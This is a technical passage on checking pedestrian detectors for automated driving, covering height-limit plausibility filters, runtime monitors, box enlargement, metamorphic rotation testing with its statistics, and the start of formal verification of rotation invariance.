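The same allowance also lets more false positives pass. With a correct horizon, the check can reject an object 40 metres away only if it is taller than about 3.6 metres. If the horizon is wrong in the other direction, the object has to be taller than 4.7 metres. If the team can estimate the pitch to within 0.2°, for example from the point where the lane markings converge, the threshold at 40 metres falls to about 2.7 metres with a correct horizon.

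The engineer can obtain e by measuring the pitch on drives that include hard braking, speed bumps and a loaded boot. e should reflect the largest errors rather than the average, because the pedestrians at risk are those the car meets when the error is largest. The allowance should also cover errors in the box. A box that is 10% too tall adds 10% to the estimated height when the distance comes from lidar. With the ground-plane method, it can add more or less, depending on which edge is wrong.

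*Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) measured a similar trade-off for object positions. Its monitor compares detected objects with a grid built from sensor data. In a pedestrian scenario, these checks raised no false alarms until the position noise exceeded about 0.3 metres. With grid cells of 0.2 metres, the monitor found more than 90% of position errors of 0.4 metres. With cells of 0.5 metres, the smallest error it could reliably find rose to 0.7 metres.

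### Filter or fallback

A team can use the height limit as a filter or as a fallback, and the two uses lead to opposite errors. A filter removes every detected pedestrian above the limit. This eliminates some false positives, but if the filter removes a real pedestrian, it creates a false negative that the network had not made. A fallback treats every object under the limit as a pedestrian whenever the classifier is unsure. It can recover people the classifier would have missed, but it adds false positives.

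Salay and Czarnecki describe several software architectures that use a partial specification while the car is driving. In one, called runtime verification with fail safety, a monitor compares each output with the specification. A violation switches the function off and brings the system to a safe state. This corresponds to the plausibility checks and external monitoring that ISO 26262 lists for detecting errors.

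Switching off the detector is a drastic response to a violated height limit. If the detector processes ten images a second and the monitor wrongly reports a violation in one image out of 10,000, pedestrian detection shuts down about every 17 minutes. The monitor would need to wait for several violations in a row before switching the detector off, or the system would need a milder response, such as slowing down.

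In a gated architecture, a programmed rule comes first and the network handles only the inputs that the rule cannot classify. With the height limit as the rule, anything measured as taller than 2.44 metres is classified as not a pedestrian. The final answers are the same as with a filter placed after the network, but developers can train the network on only the remaining inputs, which may make its task easier. However, the mismeasured person at 40 metres never reaches the network, so the system has no second classification to record or compare. Salay and Czarnecki justify the gate on the grounds that the specification is reliable wherever it applies. For a height limit, the measurement must be reliable too.

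Salay and Czarnecki's conservative fallback adapts the Simplex architecture, which was first proposed for control systems. The system uses a trained classifier's answer when the classifier's confidence is high. When confidence is low, it instead classifies any object under 8 feet as a pedestrian, so that the planner allows for unpredictable movement. This rule is the converse of the necessary condition, and it is false for litter bins, parked cars and dogs. It still errs on the safe side because all pedestrians are under 8 feet. They accept that using the rule for every object would be unrealistic, but argue that it is more efficient than treating every uncertain object as a pedestrian, since it excludes the tall ones.

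The fallback does nothing when the classifier is confident and wrong. It also needs a list of objects from a source other than the pedestrian detector, because it can't measure the height of a person no sensor has reported as an object. In the Tempe crash, the radar did detect an object. If the system had treated the repeated changes in Elaine Herzberg's classification as low confidence, a fallback rule could have classified her as a pedestrian throughout.

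*Safe Perception* (2022) proposes a monitor designed to keep the false negative rate below 0.2% and the false positive rate below 2%.

A compromise is to keep the bounding box of an over-tall "pedestrian" but change its class to "unknown object", so the car can still avoid it. This is safe only if the planner accounts for the possibility that unknown objects will move, which the Uber software did not do.

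### What a height filter has achieved in tests

The most direct measurements come from Yuan, Stathaki and Ren (2024), in *Mean Height Aided Post-Processing for Pedestrian Detection*. Their filter needs neither metres nor a distance sensor. On a flat road, people whose feet are in the same row of pixels are equally far from the camera, so their heights in pixels can be compared directly. The researchers divided the image into bands four pixels high and calculated the mean height of pedestrians standing in each band. The filter keeps a box of height h if

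|h / mean height − 1| ≤ α

for its own band or one nearby. They chose α = 0.8 for the Caltech dataset and 0.5 for CityPersons, both of which consist of street scenes filmed from cars. With α = 0.5, a box may be between half and one and a half times the mean height. If the mean is 1.7 metres, that is 0.85 to 2.55 metres, though the use of nearby bands widens the range. The lower bound is not a true necessary condition, because a toddler can be shorter than 0.85 metres.

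The filter also uses a small network to score how likely each band is to contain pedestrians' feet. The filter then removes boxes in unlikely bands, which eliminates false detections of pedestrians standing in the sky.

Yuan and colleagues measured the log-average miss rate, which averages the share of missed pedestrians over thresholds that give between one false positive per hundred images and one per image. A filter can lower this rate even though it cannot find missed pedestrians, because removing false positives lets the detector use a lower threshold and report more people for the same number of false positives.

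On pedestrians at least 50 pixels high and mostly visible, the full filter lowered the miss rate of the researchers' main detector from 4.14% to 3.89% on Caltech and from 10.63% to 10.28% on CityPersons. Most of the gain came from the scores for the bands, which alone lowered the Caltech miss rate to 3.92%. Adding the height rule lowered it by only another 0.03 percentage points. In a separate comparison, the height rule alone lowered the miss rate from 4.14% to 4.02%, so the two parts remove many of the same boxes.

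On the CityPersons images, a detector called CSP made 2,385 correct detections and 2,135 false ones. The complete filter removed 55 of the false detections, or 2.6%, and two of the correct ones, at least one of which was of a heavily occluded pedestrian. After the band scores had removed the other 52 false detections, the height rule removed only three, and it removed neither of the correct ones.

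With a stronger detector, Cascade R-CNN, the filter slightly lowered the miss rate on the easier Caltech pedestrians, from 1.48% to 1.44%, but raised it from 25.5% to 29.1% on the set that includes small and partly hidden people. Yuan and colleagues explain that detectors of this type refine their boxes in several stages and have already learned the usual sizes, so the filter has few false positives left to remove. The filter can still remove real people, and it slightly reduced the share of pedestrians found even on the images used to choose its settings.

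The researchers also warn that the rule can fail on hills and overpasses and cause missed pedestrians. They suggest either choosing settings that keep as many real people as possible or not applying the filter to such scenes. The second option requires a reliable way to recognise a hill first.

The gains may be small partly because many false positives have a plausible size. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018) reports that about 75% of the analysed false positives were less than 80 pixels high. With the camera of the worked example, a 1.8-metre person is 80 pixels high at 22.5 metres, about the distance at which a 1° pitch error starts to push that person over the limit. Beyond that distance, the check needs a wide tolerance. The larger false positives were often depictions, reflections or clothes, and the detector gave them high scores. The check can measure their height more accurately,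 but many of them are the size of a person.

A team should therefore sort its detector's false positives before building a filter. *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016) sorted 402 false positives and 148 false negatives by hand, dividing the false positives into eleven groups by appearance. A similar count would show how many false positives a height limit could remove at most.

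### Posters, reflections and people on vehicles

The distance and ground-plane formulas can disagree about an object that does not stand on the road. The table shows the results for the camera in the worked example, assuming the horizon is correct. Each object appears 20 metres away, and each person or reflection is 1.8 metres tall unless stated otherwise.

| What the box contains | Height from lidar | Height from ground plane | Result with a limit of 2.44 m |
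|---|---|---|---|
| Person standing on the road | 1.8 m | 1.8 m | Both methods keep the person |
| Person standing on a truck bed 0.9 m high | 1.8 m | 4.5 m | The ground-plane method rejects a real person |
| Person with the lower 1.1 m of the body behind a parked car | 0.7 m | 2.6 m | The ground-plane method rejects a real person |
| Bus passenger, visible from 1.2 to 2.0 m above the road | 0.8 m | 4.0 m | Only the ground-plane method rejects the passenger |
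| Life-size poster with its feet 0.3 m above the road | 1.8 m | 2.25 m | Both methods keep a false positive |
| Billboard figure 4 m tall, feet 1 m above the road | 4.0 m | 12 m | Both methods reject a false positive |
| Reflection in a shop window 15 m away | 1.35 m | 1.8 m | Both methods keep a false positive |

The person behind the parked car is the most worrying case, because people who step out from between cars are at particular risk. The box ends where the car hides the body, and the ground-plane formula wrongly uses that edge as the position of the feet. Detectors trained on full-body boxes estimate where the hidden feet are, which helps if the estimate is accurate. The team could also skip the check whenever another object covers the lower edge of the box.

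Posters and reflections mostly pass the height check, and benchmark results can hide this. According to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of street-scene datasets, CityPersons labels people on posters and reflections in windows as "ignore". Evaluations usually leave such regions out, so detections there don't affect the score, whether or not a filter removes them. The survey also shows annotations that wrongly mark reflections on cars, passengers behind bus windows and figures on posters as people. If a filter correctly removed one of these detections, the evaluation would count it as a missed pedestrian.

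*WildDet3D* (2026) describes a system that estimates 3D boxes from images, and its large labelling project needed separate filters for size and for depictions. A language model estimated the usual dimensions of each type of object, and 3D labels outside that range were marked unusable, with a tolerance factor of 1.5 for people and cars. Checks on size and geometry removed 15–20% of all labels. A vision-language model then looked for posters, reflections and screens, and caught about 2%. These figures cover thousands of object types, and many of the size violations probably came from errors in estimated depth rather than from objects of the wrong kind. The filters were used to build a dataset, where losing a correct label does little harm, but in a car the same tolerance could discard a detection of a real person.

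### Monitors that use more than height

*Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) notes that a monitor cannot directly detect a missed object, a ghost object or a box of the wrong size, because the correct answer is not available at run time. It can only look for contradictions, and height is one of several properties it can check. *A Plausibility-based Fault Detection Method for High-level Fusion Perception Systems* (2020), for example, relates an object's type to the speeds it can physically reach. An object classified as a pedestrian but moving at 60 km/h is probably not a pedestrian.

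In *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) turned such rules into short programs called model assertions. Each takes a model's inputs and outputs and returns a score for how serious an apparent error is. One assertion counts the boxes from a lidar detector that overlap no box from the camera detector. Others flag an object that vanishes and reappears in a video, or three vehicles that overlap heavily. Each assertion took at most 60 lines of code, including helper functions.

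For each assertion, the researchers inspected 50 randomly chosen flagged examples. Depending on the assertion, 88% to 100% of these examples contained a real model error, including 98% for the comparison of lidar and camera. The model made some of these errors with very high confidence, up to the 94th percentile of all boxes, so a Simplex fallback triggered by low confidence would not have caught them. The researchers inspected only flagged examples, so these figures do not measure what share of all errors the assertions found. The driving tests covered only vehicles, and their data had two images per second, too few to check for flickering.

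Comparing camera and lidar detections can reveal a false negative, which a height limit cannot. If the lidar detector finds an object where the camera detector finds nothing, at least one of them is wrong. The assertion does not flag a pedestrian that both detectors miss.

Kang and colleagues also retrained a video detector on corrections that their assertions had generated automatically, which raised its mean average precision from 34.4 to 49.9 out of 100. For a height limit, the equivalent would be to collect rejected boxes, have people label them, and add the confirmed false positives to the training data. The labeling would also uncover real pedestrians whom the filter had rejected.

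More recent monitors compare whole perception systems. In *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), a majority of independent perception models must confirm each object in a safety zone around the vehicle before the system uses the detection. The monitor raises a safety flag if the models' measurements differ by more than a tolerance derived from the hazard analysis. Like the height filter, the majority rule can remove correct detections, such as a pedestrian that only one of three models detects. The flag matters most in this case, and the vehicle should respond by slowing down.

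In *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar*, Engert, Zaumseil and Brandmeier (2026) use a physical model to correct a network's outputs instead of discarding them. Their program takes the position, size and heading that the network predicts for a vehicle and calculates the radar reflections that such a vehicle should produce. It compares these with the measured reflections and adjusts the heading if they do not match. This improved heading accuracy by about 19% on 1,192 real radar frames. The model relies on features of vehicles, such as straight edges and rotating wheels, so pedestrians would need a different one.

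### Enlarging the box

Some errors can be reduced without rejecting any detections. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (Cheng, Schuster and Burton, 2021) addresses predicted boxes that cover only part of a pedestrian. A planner might treat the uncovered part as free space and drive into it, so the paper defines a detection as safe if the predicted box completely contains the labelled one.

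On the training images, their program measures how much each predicted box would have to grow to cover its label. It stores the largest factors and enlarges every box by them during driving. In their worked example, the factors are 1.9 for width and 1.2 for height. The larger boxes make the car keep away from more empty space than it needs to.

They then tried to prove with a computer that the enlarged boxes cover every pedestrian in the operational design domain. They assumed that the boxes cover every label in the training data and that whatever holds in the training data also holds on the road. They acknowledge that the second assumption is extremely strong, but even with it the proof failed. It succeeded only after they added the assumption that each label covers the actual pedestrian and the mathematical rule that if A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C. The added assumption matters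 in practice because a carelessly drawn label can leave out an arm or a foot.

Schuster, Seferis and colleagues (2022), in *Unaligned but Safe*, replaced the measured factor with a worst-case one. Suppose that the predicted and true boxes always have an intersection over union of at least α. In the worst case, the predicted box covers only a share α of the true width and lines up with one side. For a true width l, its half-width αl/2 then has to grow by (1 − α)l to reach the other side, so the factor is

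k = (αl/2 + (1 − α)l) / (αl/2) = (2 − α) / α

For α = 0.5, this gives a factor of 3. In simulated street scenes, the largest factor the researchers measured for car widths was 2.26, and the mean was 1.075. The guarantee is therefore conservative, because it triples the size of every box to allow for cases that rarely occur. It also applies only when there is a box with enough overlap. Enlarging boxes does not recover a pedestrian the detector missed entirely, and it makes the box around a ghost pedestrian bigger.

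A system that uses both a height limit and enlargement should check the height of the original box before enlarging it. If the system first makes each box 1.2 times as high and then calculates the height from a lidar distance, everyone taller than 2.03 metres exceeds the limit of 2.44 metres.

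## Testing rotation invariance with transformed images

A tester can check whether a network still detects a pedestrian in a slightly rotated picture by rotating the picture and running the network again. This is a form of metamorphic testing, which compares a program's outputs on related inputs, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct output for either input. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2025) explains the idea with a program that calculates sines. A tester who does not know the sine of a number x can still run the program on x and on x + 2π. The two sines are equal, so if the outputs differ, the program has a defect.

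Testers call the original input the source and the changed one the follow-up. A metamorphic relation is a rule for how the two outputs must relate, given how the two inputs differ. To test a classifier for rotation invariance, testers rotate the source image by an angle within the chosen range to make the follow-up, and the classifier must give both images the same label.

### From source images to a violation rate

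The test has six steps:

1. Draw source images at random from recordings that cover the operational design domain. To look for missed pedestrians, keep the images in which the network correctly detects a pedestrian.
2. For each image, draw an angle from the range that the team has already justified, for example −10 to +10 degrees from the true vertical.
3. Rotate the image to that angle and change nothing else.
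4. Run the network on both images with the same settings, including the score threshold.
5. Compare the outputs using a rule written down before the test.
6. Divide the number of violations by the number of pairs to get the violation rate, and inspect every violation.

Testing only on images that the network handles correctly before they are transformed separates errors caused by the transformation from errors the network already made. Yousaf, Arrieta and colleagues (2026) did this in *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software*, for a robot that collects rubbish under water. They rotated images by up to 5 degrees either way, combined the rotation with other small changes such as scaling and shifting, and tested two open-source vision-language models, BLIP and CLIP. BLIP had classified all 30 source images correctly. But they used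 the same 30 images for CLIP, and if CLIP had misclassified one of the originals, a changed answer might have been a correction. A team testing several networks should therefore select images separately for each one. It should also report how many pedestrians this selection removes, since the network misses those people even when the image is upright.

The rate depends on how the team draws the angles. Uniform draws give 9 degrees the same weight as 1 degree, although a car rarely leans as far as 9 degrees. To estimate the rate in ordinary driving, the team should draw from the roll angles its vehicles have recorded.

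Any change in a classifier's label is a violation, but for a model that outputs a score, the tester must choose how large a change counts. The violation rate depends on that threshold. Yousaf and colleagues counted any change in the number of objects BLIP listed as a violation, but for CLIP they tried three thresholds: score changes of 1%, 3% and 5%.

Recording the scores helps even when the rule uses only labels. With a detection threshold of 0.5, a pedestrian disappears from the output whether the score falls from 0.51 to 0.49 or from 0.95 to 0.10, but the second drop is much more worrying. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, recorded both the share of changed answers and the average change in probability, partly to rule out near-ties as the only source of the changes.

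Some models, including many vision-language models, generate their output partly at random, so they can give different answers for the same image. For these models, the tester should run each source image twice and compare the violation rate with the rate of disagreement between identical runs.

### Rotating the box as well

A detector's boxes should move with the image, so the detector should be equivariant. *TigAug* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests traffic light detectors for both invariance and equivariance. Adding fog or blur to an image should not change the detections, while moving or rotating a traffic light should change its box in the same way.

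They compare the outputs by mean average precision over a whole set of images. This measure tolerates small shifts of the boxes, but it does not show whether a particular pair of images violates the relation. To inspect single failures, a tester needs a rule for each box. For example, the tester can calculate where each pedestrian box from the source image should be after the rotation and look for a detection there. The pair is a violation if no pedestrian box overlaps the expected one with at least a set IoU, or if the score has dropped by more than a set amount.

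The expected position matters a lot, because even a small rotation can move a person far across the image. When an image rotates by 10 degrees around its centre, a person 500 pixels to the side of the centre moves by 2 · 500 · sin 5° ≈ 87 pixels, almost the full height of a bounding box 100 pixels tall.

The expected size is harder to calculate because the upright rectangle that encloses the turned box is larger than the correct box, as in the earlier example of a 40-by-100-pixel box. The table compares the two at several angles, modeling the person roughly as an ellipse that just fits inside the original box.

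| Rotation | Enclosing box (pixels) | Growth in area | Tight box around the turned ellipse (pixels) | IoU of the two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2° | 43 × 101 | 10% | 40 × 100 | 0.91 |
| 5° | 49 × 103 | 25% | 41 × 100 | 0.81 |
| 10° | 57 × 105 | 50% | 43 × 99 | 0.71 |
| 30° | 85 × 107 | 126% | 61 × 89 | 0.60 |

At 10 degrees of rotation, a detector that drew a perfect box around the ellipse would reach an IoU of only 0.71 with the enclosing box. Where the dataset has the person's outline, rotating that outline and drawing a new tight box around it is better, because the tolerance can then be much stricter.

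The tolerance should depend on the distance an error in the box represents on the road. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a sideways error of 10 pixels corresponds to 20 centimetres for a person 20 metres away and 40 centimetres at 40 metres.

Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software*, used small coloured patches instead of rotation to test three detectors that find screws for a robot that repairs laptops. They set a tolerance of 0.05 for both the score and the box's IoU with the true box, and counted any larger change as a violation, even if the detection was still correct. On one detector, 17.8% of the otherwise harmless patches changed the score by more than this and 10.5% changed the IoU by more than this. On the most stable detector, the figures were about 1% and 0.02%. A test that counted only lost or wrong detections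 would have missed these differences. Isaku and colleagues leave the choice of threshold to experts in the application and suggest stricter ones where safety is at stake.

### Errors that come from the image processing

Rotating an image in software alters it in ways that a tilting camera would not. These side effects can cause violations that would never occur on the road or hide real ones.

The first side effect is a slight blur. After a rotation, most new pixels fall between old ones, so the software estimates their values, usually by averaging the nearest four. A distant pedestrian 20 pixels high loses the most detail. To check whether blur is causing a miss, the tester can rotate the source image by 10 degrees and back. The result is upright but blurred, and if the network misses the person here too, the blur is a likely cause. Rotating the image at full resolution, before shrinking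 it to the network's input size, reduces the blur.

Rotation also leaves empty corners, which many programs fill with black. Real camera images do not contain these black corners. The results of Azulay and Weiss suggest how much such choices can matter. They moved images by a single pixel and counted how often a classifier's top answer changed. For one version of ResNet50, it changed for 6.1% of images when they cut a window out of the photograph and moved the window, and for 20% when they shrank the photograph and moved it on a black background. The shrinking probably accounts for some of the difference.

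Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, ran two controls in their study of small rotations and shifts. In the first, they trained the network on images surrounded by a black margin, so that no part of the picture could leave the frame. The network's accuracy at the worst angle was 24%, compared with 45% without the margin, so the loss of picture content at the edges did not explain the errors. In the second, they filled the gaps left by the transformation with a mirror image of the border. Networks trained with one type of fill did markedly worse with the other. A tester can therefore repeat each test that found a violation, using a different fill. If the violation disappears, the corners contributed to it. Proofs, too, hold only for the fill they assume.

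Cropping avoids the empty corners but removes people at the edges of the picture, where they step off the kerb. For an image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels turned by 10 degrees, the largest upright crop of the same shape has 77% of the original width and height, and so only 60% of the area. The precondition that the person stays wholly within the frame excludes the people removed by the crop from the test, so separate tests have to cover them.

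A rotated image may show an impossible scene even if it was processed perfectly. If the car's bonnet is visible, it tilts with the rest of the picture, but a real bonnet is fixed relative to the camera and stays level in the image. A subtler error occurs with banked roads. A real car tilts with the road surface, so the road looks level in the image while people and buildings lean. Rotating an image tilts the road along with them. Testing the network on a few real or simulated recordings from banked roads can show whether this difference affects its output.

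Parts of the picture away from the person can also affect detection. Henriksson, Berger and Ursing (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Edge Cases from Occluded Pedestrians for ML Systems*, pasted a cardboard box over the upper body of pedestrians in street photographs. One of their detectors had learned to find only the lower half of the body, which the box did not cover, but its average precision for pedestrians still fell from 0.845 to 0.787.

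### Checking that the rotated images are valid

A violation counts against the network only if the follow-up image is valid, meaning that the relation should hold for it. Software can check part of this by testing whether the person's outline lies inside the frame, whether the person is still large enough, and whether the total roll is within the range. Guo, Gao and colleagues (2025) use similar checks in *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* when they insert vehicles into laser scans shared between cars. Each inserted vehicle must stand on the road in every car's view, not overlap another object, and be visible to at least one of the cooperating cars.

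People need to judge whether the image looks right. *RotBench* (Niu, Cho and colleagues, 2025) needed photographs whose orientation is recognisable after a quarter or half turn. One person accepted, rejected or flagged each photograph. Three others then saw the flagged ones in all four orientations, and the researchers discarded a photograph if two or more of them gave a wrong answer. For pedestrians, reviewers could mark every person they see in a random sample of follow-up images mixed with unrotated ones. The unrotated images would show how often reviewers miss someone even without rotation.

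The reviewers should see pairs that passed as well as violations, because invalid pairs must be removed from the total as well as from the violation count. Suppose a test of 3,000 pairs finds 30 violations, and reviewers reject 10 of them because the images are invalid. If a quarter of all the pairs are invalid, 2,250 valid pairs remain, and the violation rate is 20/2,250, or 0.89%. Dividing by all 3,000 pairs would understate it as 0.67%.

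Invalid test cases can be common. Lu and colleagues had graduate students inspect their altered images of traffic lights, which took two person-months. The students judged an average of 27.9% of the images to be unnatural, and between 32% and 56% for seven of the twelve types of change. The detectors' precision fell less when the researchers left these images out, so the unnatural images caused part of the measured drop. Handwritten test cases can also be invalid. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) built a set of easy questions, each with several close variants. After people had confirmed that the original questions were easy, an audit removed 115 of the 251 families (a question and its variants) because of ambiguous questions, wrong reference answers, variants that changed the task, or problems with the automatic grading.

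A vision-language model is a doubtful replacement for human reviewers of rotated images. Niu and colleagues asked several 2025 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, how far an image had been turned. The models nearly always recognised upright images, but none could reliably tell a quarter turn to the left from one to the right. A model can see a pedestrian without knowing the angle, but it should not be used to check that the angle is right. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, found that many models can read upside-down text but cannot predict from the upright image how it would look after the turn. A team that uses a model as a judge should therefore show it the actual rotated image.

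### How many independent trials a test contains

Suppose a test finds no violation in n independent trials. If the true violation rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that still gives the result a 5% chance is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If 3,000 trials produce no violations, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is at most about 0.1%. A single violation would raise this limit to about 0.16%.

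The calculation requires independent trials. A team with 300 images might turn each one to 10 angles and count 3,000 trials, but the angles of one image share the same person, clothes, background and light. If the network copes with one angle, it will probably cope with most of the others. Statisticians describe this with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if the results for one image are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. For k images at m angles each, the number of independent trials is roughly

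k·m / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

With ρ = 0.9, the 3,000 pairs are equivalent to about 330 independent trials, which raises the limit from 0.1% to 0.9%. With ρ = 0.2, they are equivalent to about 1,070, and the limit is 0.28%.

The correlation ρ can be low. Kelly and colleagues measured values between 0.09 and 0.20 for the twelve best models on variants of a question, though their variants differ more than two rotations of one photograph do. A test with no violations cannot be used to estimate ρ, because all its results are the same, so the cautious choice is to count each image once. If none of 300 randomly chosen images shows a violation at any of its 10 angles, at most about 1% of such images would show one in this test. This bound also requires the images to be independent, which 300 frames from the same three drives would not be.

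If the test finds violations, the tester can estimate the uncertainty with a clustered bootstrap. The program draws 300 images at random from the original 300, allowing repeats and keeping all ten results of each image together, and then recalculates the violation rate. It repeats the draw and the calculation a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the rates form the confidence interval. Kelly and colleagues use this method with families of questions in place of images. The bootstrap fails when there are no violations, since every repetition then gives a rate of zero. For scores of 100%, they switched to the Wilson interval, which runs from 97.3% to 100% for 136 out of 136 families.

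### Random angles and the worst angle

Testing at random angles measures how often the network fails, while searching for the worst angle checks whether an image has any angle at which it fails. The results can differ widely. Engstrom and colleagues tested a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The network classified 76% of the unchanged test images correctly, and 68% when each was rotated by a random angle between −30 and +30 degrees. When they tried 31 evenly spaced angles for each image and counted it as correct only if the network was right at all of them, accuracy fell to 45%. So about four in ten of the images that the network recognised upright had at least one angle at which it failed.

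The range in this experiment is three times as wide as the 10 degrees used above, and the photographs are not street scenes, so a pedestrian detector could do much better. The pattern of the failures matters more, because the angles that caused them were not next to each other. An image could pass at 4 and 8 degrees and fail at 6, so testing only the two ends of the range is not enough.

The search method also matters. Many attacks on neural networks follow the gradient, repeatedly changing the input in the direction that increases the network's error the most. For combined rotations and shifts, this method worked badly. After 200 steps, accuracy was still 63%, about the same as for a single random change. Taking the worst of 10 random changes lowered it to 48%, and trying all 775 combinations on a grid lowered it to 31%. The error has many small peaks as the angle and position vary, and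 a gradient search stops at the nearest one.

Testing rotation alone on a grid of angles takes little computation. Covering −10 to +10 degrees in steps of 0.5 degrees requires 41 angles per image. But a point 500 pixels from the centre moves more than 4 pixels between neighbouring angles, and Azulay and Weiss found that a shift of one pixel can change a network's answer. Reducing the movement to one pixel takes about 175 angles. The network could still fail at an angle between two tested ones, and only a proof can rule that out.

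Guided searches are more useful when several things change at once. Isaku and colleagues described each coloured patch by seven numbers, such as its position, radius and colour. They compared random patches with an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps the most damaging patches and varies them further. With the same number of attempts, 26.3%, 23.3% and 10.4% of the algorithm's patches caused errors on the three detectors, against 9.9%, 6.4% and 1.5% of the random ones. However, with the underwater images and BLIP, Yousaf and colleagues found random search significantly better on at least four of the 30 images.

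The share of failures in a guided search does not estimate how often the network fails in use, because the algorithm deliberately collects failures. The results can still help estimate the share of images on which the search would find a failure. If it finds none on 300 randomly chosen images, then with 95% confidence it would find one on at most about 1% of images of this kind.

### Results for driving systems

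Metamorphic testing of driving systems began with changes to whole images. According to Lu and colleagues, DeepTest, an early tool, applies weather effects and geometric changes to images to test networks that choose a steering angle. Such tests relied on a small set of handwritten relations.

Later tools generate the relations and the images automatically. *AUTOMT* (Liang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to turn traffic rules into relations, such as that a car approaching an intersection should slow down if a red light appears. Image-editing software then adds the red light to a real recording. AUTOMT found up to 20.55% more violations than the methods it was compared with. *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) limits the generated changes to those the operational design domain allows, and sets separate tolerances for the vehicle's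 path and the detected objects. Yousefizadeh and colleagues compare two versions of a driving system and search for situations in which an update has made a violation much better or worse. For rotation tests, this suggests keeping the image pairs and rerunning them after every retraining, since new failures can appear even when the overall violation rate falls.

Lu and colleagues found the largest effect of rotation in these studies. They trained four types of detector on two collections of street images and then applied twelve kinds of change to the test images. Mean average precision fell by 39.8% on average. It fell most, by 63.9%, when they cut out traffic lights, turned them by 90 degrees and pasted them back, so that upright lights became horizontal. This changes the object, like a person lying down, and provides little evidence of how the detectors would perform if the camera leaned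 by a few degrees.

Retraining the detectors on a sample of the images with rotated lights more than doubled their precision on such images, while precision on the original images stayed about the same. The original training data probably contained too few horizontal lights. However, some of the improvement may have come from the detectors adapting to traces of the editing, so images of real horizontal lights would test it better.

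Engstrom and colleagues had less success with ordinary retraining. Adding randomly rotated and shifted images to the training data raised ImageNet accuracy at the worst angle only from 45% to 47% and lowered accuracy on unchanged images from 76% to 66%. They then made ten randomly changed versions of each training image and trained on the one with the largest error. This raised accuracy at the worst angle to 61% without reducing accuracy on unchanged images. After such training, the team needs new source images for the test.

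Azulay and Weiss traced part of the problem to network design. Many networks shrink the image in stages by keeping only about every second value. If the image moves by one pixel, the network keeps different values. In one network they examined, the stages together reduce the image's width and height by a factor of 60, so exact invariance can be expected for only one in 3,600 possible shifts. More varied training data does not remove this cause.

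### Consistency of current models

The best models of late 2026 make far fewer errors on simple images, but they are not fully consistent. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on 544 easy questions, 58% of which include an image. The questions form 136 families of four variants, and each model answered every question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would answer all four variants in a family correctly four times in a row, which takes 16 correct answers. The same five models averaged 85.8%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

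Some drop is inevitable when one wrong answer in 16 counts as a failure. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread evenly and independently, its single-try score of 97.8% would mean getting all 16 tries right about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). The actual result is better because its errors are concentrated on a few questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong and half from questions that it got right only on some tries.

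These tests differ from a rotation test because the researchers knew the right answers, and the variants did not always have the same answer. But the results support testing each scene in several versions. For the twelve best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any error had errors on just one of the four variants, so a test with one version of each scene would often have missed those errors.

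Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers to mistakes in visual perception, especially misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. More reasoning helped little with these mistakes. When the researchers reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its consistency score fell by 42 percentage points on mathematical and symbolic tasks but by only 3 on vision tasks.

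Different models also tend to fail on the same variant. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models made errors on the same variant, while the other three variants together caused few errors. A team that uses a second model to check the first should therefore measure how often both are wrong on the same rotated image.

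## Proving rotation invariance over a range of angles

Even a test at 175 angles can miss a failure at an angle between two of them. A proof covers every angle in an interval, but only for one image. For example, a verifier, which is a program that searches for such proofs, might show that a network recognises the pedestrian in one photograph at every angle from −10 to +10 degrees, but it would need a separate proof for each additional photograph.

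Let g(θ) be the image rotated by the angle θ, f_i the network's score for class i, and c the correct class. The statement to prove is

f_c(g(θ)) > f_i(g(θ)) for every other class i and every θ from −10° to +10°

This is stronger than invariance because the predicted class must be correct as well as constant. The correct class is fixed in advance, so the verifier also doesn't have to compare pairs of outputs.

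### Enclosing all rotated versions of an image

Balunović, Baader and colleagues introduced the main method, DeepG, in 2019. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, reworked it for graphics processors as Super-DeepG. They work at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, and eventually want to verify networks that find the runway during landing.

The method starts with a single pixel of the rotated image. To find its brightness at angle θ, the software turns the pixel's position back by θ and looks up the original image there. For a pixel at horizontal distance u and vertical distance v from the centre, the position in the original is

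(u·cos θ + v·sin θ, −u·sin θ + v·cos θ)

The brightness at the sampled point is a weighted average of the nearest four pixels. As θ grows, the point moves along an arc and passes from one group of four pixels to the next. The rotated pixel's brightness therefore follows a curve as θ changes, with kinks where the group changes.

A verifier cannot follow thousands of such curves exactly. DeepG instead encloses each curve between two straight lines:

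a·θ + b ≤ brightness at θ ≤ a′·θ + b′

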